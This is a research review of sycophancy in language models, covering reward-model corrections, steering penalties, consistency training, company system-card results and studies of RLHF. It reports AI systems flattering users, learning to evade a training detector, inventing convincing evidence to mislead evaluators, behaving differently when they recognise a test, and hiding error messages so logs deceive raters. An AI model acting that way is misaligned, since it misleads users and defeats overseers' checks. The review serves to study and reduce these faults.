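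Their test is one of the few in this line of work to check whether the bias carries over to a trained assistant. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. They trained reward models on these pairs and used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each test prompt, they drew 50 answers and checked whether every one contained the phrase.

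| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% |
| Invariant across all answers | 62.6% |
| Invariant within chosen and within rejected answers | 19.8% |

The conditional version probably did better because good answers contained the phrase more often in this dataset. Even a perfect reward would therefore be higher on average for answers with the phrase than for those without it, so requiring the two averages to be equal conflicts with learning which answers are good.

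However, the user in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to ignore a stock phrase, which is useful against empty flattery, but not that it can distinguish warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement. Nor should a reward model ignore agreement entirely, because when a user is wrong, the reward should depend on whether the answer agrees.

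Later work has a similar limitation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal representation into a part that determines the reward and a part meant to hold irrelevant features. When they planted a misleading opening phrase in the training data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. But the phrase was "Sure, here is the response:", which doesn't express agreement with anything the user believes. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested wrong answers that flatter the user, which is more relevant, and also reported an improvement over a standard reward model.

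### When the detector is wrong

Every correction that targets agreement needs a way to recognise it, such as a probe, an AI judge or a list of phrases. Open endorsement is fairly easy to spot, but an answer can also support a belief through which points it includes. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will confuse some soft endorsements with neutrality, and that training may exploit the detector's consistent mistakes.

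Even a fairly accurate detector can fail badly. In the earlier example, the model agrees 30% of the time and the reward gap is 0.405. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, the 0.405 penalty applies only to the agreeing answers it catches. The missed answers to the flu question might explain how to take antibiotics without ever saying that they work.

| | Open agreement | Undetected agreement | Correction |
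|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| After training, β = 1 | 27% | 4% | 69% |
| After training, β = 10 | 10% | 64% | 26% |

The gap in the detector barely matters under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the model agrees 74% of the time, but the detector shows agreement falling from 27% to 10%. A larger penalty wouldn't fix this, because even if it eliminated open agreement, undetected agreement would make up 71% of the answers.

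Penalising one fault can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained it without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Nobody has shown the same effect for a penalty on agreement, but such a penalty could plausibly make a model vaguer, or make it object needlessly if the detector is poor at recognising when users are right.

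Corrections can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a bias toward long answers, scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) points to a related weakness in methods that edit a finished reward model. These methods apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance.

Checking the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers won't reliably reveal these problems, because training leads the model to write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out both a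 shift to another bias and an overcorrection. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. For an agreement penalty, people or a separate detector should measure sycophancy, since a model that has learned to evade the detector used in training will pass any test that uses it.

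## Can the model be kept from learning agreement from the same data?

Developers can limit what a model learns from preference pairs by adding a constraint inside the model, without changing the pairs or the reward. This is most useful for data like OLMo 3's, where filtering has little to remove because almost no individual answer looks sycophantic. Developers don't have to find the pairs that teach agreement, but they do need a way to recognise agreement in the model's activations.

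### Finding a direction for giving way

Fel and colleagues took the difference between two average activations, as Vennemeyer and colleagues had done. They started with OLMo 3 7B as it was after supervised fine-tuning, asked it multiple-choice questions, challenged its correct answers in 17 different ways, and sorted the resulting 4,706 conversations by what the model did next. It switched to a wrong answer in 2,217 of them and kept the right one in 2,489. For each conversation, the researchers averaged the activations over the model's final reply, at a layer about halfway through the network. The direction is then

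v = (average when the model gave way − average when it held firm) / length of that difference.

A direction found this way might accompany sycophancy without influencing it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried steering with several directions, adding a multiple of each to the activations while the model answered. The most effective one was based on replies that explicitly stated a stance, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". Steering along it could reduce how often the model gave way from 90% to 0%, and the replies stayed mostly coherent. A random direction reduced the rate only to 43%.

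The direction that Blank and colleagues used for filtering steered less well, and a developer has to train a sycophantic model before computing it.

Other directions can also influence sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered already trained Gemma and Qwen models along directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, which were found without any examples of sycophancy. The selected role directions weakened the models' leaning towards sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, although they were rather different from the purpose-built one. These results don't prove that the directions work through separate mechanisms, but they are a reason to check how a model constrained along one direction behaves, because it may have learned to agree by another route.

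### Adding the direction during training

A developer can reduce sycophancy in a finished model by steering, which means subtracting the sycophancy direction whenever the model answers. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed using such a direction earlier, during fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning the trait. As Lambert explains, their method automatically extracts a trait's direction from a plain-language description of the trait.

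Preventative steering deliberately adds a direction for the unwanted trait during training. If fitting the training data would push the model towards agreement, the added direction supplies some of that push, so training changes the weights less. The developer removes the direction when training ends.

Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 1 unit towards agreement. If the developer adds 0.8 throughout training, the weights need to learn only the other 0.2, which is all that remains when the developer stops adding the 0.8. If the developer adds 1.5, the weights learn a shift of −0.5, and the model ends up less agreeable than it was before training. The effects don't add up this neatly in a real network, so a developer has to find the right strength by experiment.

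Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a written instruction. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Because the instruction accounts for the agreement in the training answers, training does less to make agreement the model's default. The developer removes the instruction before users talk to the model.

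An instruction to agree should work best when the training answers visibly agree with someone. It is less clear what the instruction could account for in the OLMo 3 pairs, where the chosen answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

### Penalising dependence on the direction

Fel and colleagues tried both methods on the OLMo 3 data, along with a penalty of their own. DPO trains the model to widen the preference margin, which is how much more the probability of the chosen answer has risen during training than that of the rejected one. The model can widen the margin by using any difference between the two answers, including differences that lie along the direction for giving way. The penalty discourages the model from using differences along that direction.

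The new loss is

L = L_DPO + λ · E[(g · a)²],

where a is the size of the activation's component along the direction v, and g is the rate at which the margin changes as that component grows. Their product estimates how much the direction contributes to the margin. E is an average over the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, if a is 2 and g is 0.3, the direction contributes about 0.6 to the margin. With λ at 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.6², or about 0.11. If the model instead learns to prefer the chosen answer for its clarity or accuracy, g might fall to 0.05, which would reduce the contribution to 0.1 and the penalty to 0.003.

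A probe used as a reward penalty instead lowers the score of answers that look sycophantic. The penalty can affect a pair of answers even when neither agrees with anyone, if the probe's direction helps separate them.

Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on nearly 125,000 of the strong-weak pairs. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on these pairs had roughly tripled the rate at which the model gave in when challenged. With the penalty, the rate stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of the gains that DPO normally brings on six benchmarks of general ability. In the run they describe in most detail, Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction every ten training steps, because how a model represents agreement can shift as its weights change, but a direction fixed at the start also worked.

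A low learning rate is a useful comparison because it reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Filtering the data, penalising individual answers and inoculation prompting did about as well, so the model lost a similar share of DPO's benefits when they reduced sycophancy. Preventative steering did better than these methods, but not as well as the penalty.

Fel and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods need a visible sign of the behaviour in the data, whereas preventative steering and the penalty change the direction of the learning. That fits Blank and colleagues' findings about the pairs, but it is still a guess. Two other versions of the penalty also failed. One measured how the margin changed when the researchers added random noise along the direction, and the other swapped the component along the direction with another example's. All three versions are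 supposed to measure the same dependence, so it is a little worrying that only one worked.

The benefit seems to come from a specific part of the network. The researchers took a model trained with ordinary DPO and replaced five consecutive layers with the corresponding layers from the penalised model. The best choice was the five layers leading up to the point where the penalty acts. Replacing them recovered about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, and the average benchmark score stayed within 0.6 points. Replacing single layers after that point recovered none of the reduction.

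The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1 in each case, so a developer may need to try only a few values. The result for the 32B model is the least certain, because ordinary DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic, leaving less to prevent. After training with the penalty, a refitted probe could still detect agreement from the 7B model's activations.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from sycophancy-inducing pairs without becoming more sycophantic, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy. The researchers found the direction in conversations where a user challenges a multiple-choice answer, and tested the model on the same type of conversation. Since praise seems to have a largely separate direction, a penalty on giving in to challenges may have no effect on flattery.

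The conversations used to find the direction also leave out cases where the model was wrong and the user was right. The direction might therefore represent changing an answer in general, not just changing it wrongly. If so, the penalty could make a model slower to accept valid corrections, and neither the sycophancy test nor the general benchmarks would detect this. A developer could check by also challenging the model when its answers are wrong.

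The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. OLMo 3 gave in almost every time the user named a wrong option even before DPO, and keeping a model at that level would not help. To reduce sycophancy further, a developer needs training that teaches the model to resist wrong suggestions.

### Using the model's own plain answer

Consistency training needs no human labels or reward to keep a model from learning agreement. A model that changes its answer when the user expresses an opinion often answers correctly when the opinion is left out. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses that answer as the training target for the prompt that includes the opinion.

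The basic version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with 5 and 4 as the options.
2. The researchers add a remark in which the user favours the wrong option: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. They fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt.

Wei and colleagues had also trained models to disregard a user's opinion, but they needed questions with known answers. Here the target is the answer the model gave when it hadn't seen the user's opinion. This makes the model steadier but not more knowledgeable, so if that answer was wrong, the model learns to stick to it.

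Irpan and colleagues also developed a version that works on activations. It minimises

the average of ‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the model before training. The average runs over every layer and over the words with which both prompts end. It leaves out the user's remark, since the plain prompt contains nothing to compare it with.

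They first checked that this was a sensible target by copying activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with the opinion. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. That is about as high as it could go, because Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the plain questions wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13% of the time even without the user's influence.

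The researchers then trained five Google models and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer suggested by the user. The DPO column shows the results of training on the same material as preference pairs, where the answer to the plain prompt is chosen and the answer to the prompt with the opinion is rejected.

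| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

The gains are partial. If errors are again spread evenly, a Gemma 3 27B that was not influenced by the user would avoid the suggested answer about 94% of the time. Training the model on its own answers raised its rate to 79.5%, which closed a little less than half of the gap between its starting rate and 94%. The same training closed about 30% of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started much higher.

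Accuracy on the plain questions changed little. Training on answers raised it by up to two points in the Gemma models and lowered it from 90.3% to 89.1% in Gemini. Training on activations lowered it by 2.5 points in Gemini and 2.4 points in Gemma 2 2B, but slightly raised it in the other three models. The two versions seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, even as the model's answers to them became more alike.

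The DPO results are harder to explain. DPO was the best method for the smallest model, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic. This happened even though the chosen answers were Gemini's own, given without any pressure. One possible reason is that Gemini usually resisted the user's suggestion anyway, so the two answers in most pairs differed only in ways unrelated to sycophancy. DPO would then have had many incidental differences to learn from, much as it did in the OLMo 3 data. Irpan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

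The source of the training answers also matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers that the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo had given to the same questions, it avoided the user's suggestion less often than before (81.4%), and its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A developer who reuses an old anti-sycophancy dataset could therefore badly harm a newer model. Consistency training lets the developer generate new targets for each model.

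These tests covered opinions stated alongside a multiple-choice question, so they don't show whether a model would also keep its answer when a user challenges it later in the conversation. A user's opinion can also be useful evidence, as when an electrician says which wire is live. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore certain remarks might learn to ignore too much. A sensible precaution would be to include training prompts in which the user's remark contains real information and should change the answer.

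Personal advice is harder because the method needs a plain version of the prompt. When someone describes a quarrel with a sister, their opinion is part of the story, and deleting "I think I was right" still leaves a one-sided account. A developer could have another model rewrite the story neutrally, but would then have to rely on that model to separate the facts from the user's side of the argument.

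## What have the companies changed, and how agreeable are assistants now?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large drops in sycophancy since the spring of 2025, and OpenAI has trained a generation of models directly against it. Assistants still vary greatly in how sycophantic they are, and many agree with more falsehoods when they know something about the user.

### OpenAI's promises and its written rule

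OpenAI first responded to the April 2025 episode by promising to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. In a fuller account a few days later, it also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. Volunteers would try some new models before general release.

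These commitments directly address OpenAI's mistake, which was to trust good metrics over its own testers' unease. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how well the company has kept them, because it can cancel a launch without telling the public.

When OpenAI released the update, its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, so the rule alone wasn't enough to prevent it. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant may acknowledge why a user holds a view on a factual question, but the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for comments on their ideas or work, it should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The Model Spec also rules out white lies, so if a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will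 forgive him, the assistant shouldn't promise that she will.

The Model Spec's examples show more clearly where OpenAI draws the line. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and a reply that only admires it breaks the rule by not mentioning this. The approved reply points out the missing pattern and suggests adding a sensory detail, but also calls the poem "unique and evocative". That might well count as excessive praise under Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition. OpenAI seems to be stricter about omitted criticism than excessive praise.

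Another example shows how hard sycophancy is to label. A user asks about a definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels one reply sycophantic because it calls the definition great, even though this contradicts the user. A second reply finds merit in the user's complaint, and OpenAI faults it only for not being constructive. A test that counted agreement with the user would flag only the second reply.

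Explicit instructions can probably override OpenAI's rule against flattery. OpenAI gives it the same level of authority as its rule against lying, which a developer or user can override by asking openly but not by hinting. So a company building a companion app on OpenAI's models could presumably request more flattery, while a user who only seems to want praise should still get an honest opinion.

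OpenAI has continued to revise the document. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a mistaken belief that a question takes for granted.

### A sycophancy score in the reward

OpenAI used the most direct remedy in GPT-5, released in August 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model less than further training does. It therefore collected replies to conversations resembling real use, scored them for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. This was in effect an agreement penalty of the kind that Shapira and colleagues analysed, although OpenAI did not publish the penalty's size or explain how it identified sycophancy.

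The company then scored the new models on a fixed set of messages that might prompt sycophantic replies. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version's score is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning version's is 72% lower. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

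The A/B result is the more convincing of the two because it comes from a random sample of replies to real users. But OpenAI gave only the relative change, and a 75% drop could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 4% to 1%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new reward. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. Meta's researchers made that kind of comparison when they varied the weight on heart emoji. OpenAI also did not state whether the grader used in training produced the test results. If it did, the results could miss any agreement the grader overlooks. The system card's section on sycophancy has no measure of needless objections or a discouraging tone.

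System prompts may be more effective than OpenAI thinks. In the *FIGS* tests, the warm prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy by about the same proportion as the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The two reductions come from different tests, so they don't allow a fair comparison of prompting and training, but the result suggests that a good prompt can still make a newer model less sycophantic.

In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published a broader test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They measured how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of its requirements. An AI judge compared each reply with the spec and a short rubric, then rated it from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, the instant version of GPT-5 in 82% and its reasoning version in 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking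 reached 84% and 87%.

This is only weak evidence about sycophancy. The test averages fewer than three conversations per requirement, so a model could improve overall while flattering people as much as before. GPT-5 Thinking judged the replies and received the highest score, so it may have favoured replies like its own. Guo and Wolfe point out that newer models have an advantage because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older ones. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously and describe the test as a low-resolution view of the whole document.

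### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI intended to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but did not finally remove it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour among users also centred on the model.

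Users' attachment to the old model appears to be part of the reason for the delay. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Newgas wrote that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and then received a flood of complaints urging it to bring the old model back. Newgas suggested that the company could conclude either that sycophancy is frightening and worth great effort to avoid, or that a model's popularity depends on it.

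People may have complained for reasons other than missing the flattery. Newgas also thought OpenAI had botched the launch, leaving many users with lower usage limits and weaker models. Daily users of GPT-4o might also have missed its style or disliked losing a familiar product. Still, the episode fits the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated affirming replies more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again. A company that makes its assistant less agreeable has reason to worry that some customers will object.

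OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. It announced no change to its API at the time, so developers could keep building products with the model. OpenAI had hoped to replace GPT-4o with the original GPT-5 in August, but it retired both from ChatGPT on the same day.

Since then, OpenAI has kept adjusting how its assistants talk. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, and less than three weeks later it gave the same model a more measured and grounded tone. In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, citing user feedback, and then cut phrases meant to tease the user into continuing, such as "You'll never believe". Users can also choose a base style and adjust how warm ChatGPT sounds.

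These changes don't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, but OpenAI describes them in terms of tone and usefulness and gives no sycophancy scores. The experiments on warmth are a good reason to measure sycophancy after any change in a model's manner. A caveat that users find tiresome may sometimes be the only part of a reply that corrects them.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic has reported reductions of a similar size. According to a secondhand assessment, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. The company used Petri, a set of tests in which AI models audit other models. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests to compare their new models with their older ones, so the similar percentages don't show that their assistants are now equally agreeable.

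The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses had become slightly more common. These are replies that Anthropic considers excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may have different causes, but such an increase would be expected if training made a model more willing to object without making it equally good at judging when an objection is useful.

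Anthropic has also studied how to train behaviour that lasts outside the tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them for misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on that test, even though giving advice is a rather different task. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score, but separate audits showed no such gain.

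The dilemmas were not about flattery, so the study doesn't show that the same training would make Claude less sycophantic. It does give developers a reason to distrust a model's good results on the type of sycophancy question it was trained on. Teaching a model why an honest answer serves the user might carry over better to personal advice, where the right reply depends on the details and there are few standard answers to copy.

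Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is more pessimistic about such training in general. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is consistent with the earlier study, which found one kind of training that carried over and another that didn't, but it suggests that successes are not yet routine, even at a company that has worked on the problem for years.

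### Scores for the newest models

The newest assistants are harder to assess because they are better at recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

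cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to a figure in the Mythos 5.2 system card. Investigators with access to the model's internal activations reviewed its automated audits, and a judge then scored each conversation for signs that the model knew it was in a test. In 43% of conversations, the judge connected this awareness to a choice the model made. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

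In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The figure doesn't show how far the model departs from this, or in which direction, and cheema criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of the effect. For sycophancy, the worry is that a model corrects people more readily when it suspects a test. A false sum followed by "Are you sure?" looks like a test, but a long, rambling message about a sister doesn't. Using samples of real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, largely avoids this problem but requires protecting users' privacy.

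OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own recent tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It advises reading the results together with the remaining failures and the evidence that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated.

Outside tests show that sycophancy remains common in some recent models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash on *FIGS* and DeepSeek V4 Flash on a test of unearned praise. The two tests measure different faults, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. They also can't be used to estimate scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

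A newer model isn't necessarily better at everything related to sycophancy. In September 2026, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a standard set of safety tests that covers users' wellbeing.

### Users in distress

Agreement can do the most harm when someone is losing touch with reality. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included examples of such conversations, in which the assistant should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. That month the company also updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations. Those standards also cover recognising distress and pointing people towards help, so not all of the reduction is in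 sycophancy.

Independent testing also found improvement. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing or role-play about suicide.

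OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to study how their chatbot apps differ from the APIs that most outside researchers test. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own app, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Many published results may therefore describe an assistant slightly different from the one most people use.

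Assistants are particularly prone to agreeing with users in long conversations. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran conversations between simulated users with delusions and models from the Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models pushed back when told partway through to be honest, or when asked to assess their own behaviour, but they affirmed the delusion again within a few turns of the user resuming the original story.

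The models had the knowledge to object, since they correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra showed them outside the conversation. Stating that the user was a senior expert had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content. Luthra's untested explanation is that the model treats its earlier agreement as a cue for what to write next, so one correction can't outweigh many validating replies. Most of these experiments used a single small model and few samples, but they show why a good score on isolated messages may be a poor guide to how a model behaves on the tenth turn of a conversation.

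### What happens when the assistant knows the user

Many assistants now remember facts about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether this makes 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta more sycophantic. They used 3,298 test messages written for 953 invented people, similar to the messages in their experiment on rubrics. The claims in the messages covered facts, morals, the users' beliefs about themselves, their work, and the nature of AI.

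When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement across 3,298 messages ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Developers generally use some form of preference training, so differences this large would be hard to explain if such training made sycophancy unavoidable.

The researchers then added a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long conversation, or both. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed on average.

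| What came before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A profile matching the user | +6.97 |
| A matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| A matching profile, then a long exchange about science, maths and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long exchange about science, maths and coding | −1.45 |

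A profile of someone else made little difference by itself, so it mattered that the profile matched the user, presumably because a matching profile indicated what that user would like to hear. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different invented person, which suggests that a social setting also contributes.

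Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so an increase of seven points means nearly a third more inappropriate agreement. Every model became more sycophantic with a matching profile, though the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without GPT-4o Mini, the average increase would still be about 5.9 points, so one weak model doesn't account for the result.

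The models also wrongly agreed most often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, they did so for 34.2% of these users' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Similarly, in Chatbot Arena's votes, users who seemed closed to disagreement and were right favoured agreeable answers most strongly. Adding a profile increased inappropriate agreement by almost exactly seven points for both medium-stakes and high-stakes claims, so its effect was no smaller when the stakes were higher.

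These results strengthen OpenAI's earlier suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, but they are not estimates for ordinary use. The profiles were explicit and artificial, and each matched the message that followed, whereas a real assistant's memory may be patchy or irrelevant. The researchers also wrote the messages to invite agreement, so the rates should be higher than in everyday conversation.

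All 14 models are older than the current ones. The most recent included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several dated from 2024 or 2025. The average therefore doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would respond to a profile. The result for Claude 4.6 Opus does show that a matching profile need not change a model's behaviour much.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers withhold or rewrite profiles when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. This could help without any retraining, but the assistant would first have to recognise that the user might be wrong. Some personal details, such as an allergy or a medical condition, are needed for a correct answer. A developer would have to remove information that reveals what the user wants to hear while keeping the facts that should change the assistant's advice.

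## Which faults can no change of preferences repair?

A comparison records only which answer a rater picked, not whether the rater could check the answer, how much the choice mattered to them, or whether the answer helped them. Collecting more comparisons won't supply this information. To that extent, sycophancy is a limit of learning from preferences. But some of the best-known arguments for such a limit depend on what raters can see or which answers they compare, and developers can change both.

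*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between problems that better practice could solve within RLHF and more fundamental ones that call for other methods. The question matters beyond flattery because, in experiments by Denison and colleagues (2024), models trained to flatter went on to behave in worse ways.

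### When raters can't check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied people who had little time to judge difficult answers. In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, and paid them more for correct judgments.

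The reading task used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in answers people approved | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
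|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less, and their programs were harder to read. The evaluators still made an effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

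These numbers are now hard to take as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models were never given the passage. The model in training received only the start of it, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

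Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, the full passages and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model may have contributed to the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information to imitate real raters, who can't read everything.

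Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. The rerun suggests that much of the problem in this case arose because raters lacked information. A developer can often fix that by giving raters the source text, a fact-checking tool or more time, but this won't work for claims that nobody has checked.

### A rater who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program that needs it. The rater sees only a log, where a failed installation normally leaves an error message. But the assistant can suppress that message, which makes the log look as if the assistant never tried to install the second program.

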